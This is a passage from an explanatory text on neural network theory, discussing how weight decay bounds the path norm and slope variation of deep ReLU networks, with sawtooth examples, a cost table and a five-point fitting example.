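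In general, the path norm of a network is at most C^(L/2), where C is its weight-decay penalty. Nakhleh and Nowak obtain this from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Together with the limit on I(f), it gives for one input

∫|f″(x)| dx ≤ 2·R_L(f)^(L/2).

For the sawtooth made of m tents, the left-hand side is 2·4^m and L is 2m, so the cost is at least 4. The stacked network achieves this value, so the cost is exactly 4.

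| Tents composed | Layers of weights | Peaks | Total variation of slope | Smallest path norm | Weight-decay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 | 4 |

If the value of the weight-decay penalty is at most 1, the total variation of the slope is at most 2 at every depth. For larger values, the total variation that weight decay allows can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

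Nakhleh and Nowak argue that many known advantages of depth, including the one found by Parkinson and colleagues, rely on this compounding. The table supports this for the sawtooth, whose number of layers grows. The argument is weaker for the comparison of one hidden layer with two. At L = 3, a weight-decay penalty of order d^(5/2) implies a path norm of at most order d^(15/4), which is still polynomial in d, while a network with one hidden layer needs an exponential norm. The advantage of the second hidden layer therefore remains under the path norm, so compounded rescaling cannot be its main cause.

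In a deep network, weight decay can still select the fit with the least bending. One example is the five points (0, 0), (¼, 1), (½, 0), (¾, 1) and (1, 0). The slopes between them are 4, −4, 4 and −4, so every exact fit has an I(f) of at least 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 32 and a cost at L = 4 of at least √16 = 4. Two composed tents fit the points at exactly this cost. A fit that is not straight between neighbouring points has a larger I and therefore a higher cost, so the minimum-cost fit joins the points by straight lines, as it does with one hidden layer.

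These data suit a composition of two tents unusually well. More generally, depth can change which of two functions has the lower penalty. At L = 2, the single neuron 1,500,000·max(0, x) has a penalty of 1.5 million, less than the 2.1 million for the sawtooth with 512 peaks. At L = 20, the neuron's penalty is about 4.15 and the sawtooth's is 4. Weight decay in a deep network therefore limits how steep and how bent a function can be, but it is not simply a penalty on total bending. Ongie and Parhi list finding a more explicit description of the functions with finite penalty at L above 2 as a principal open problem.
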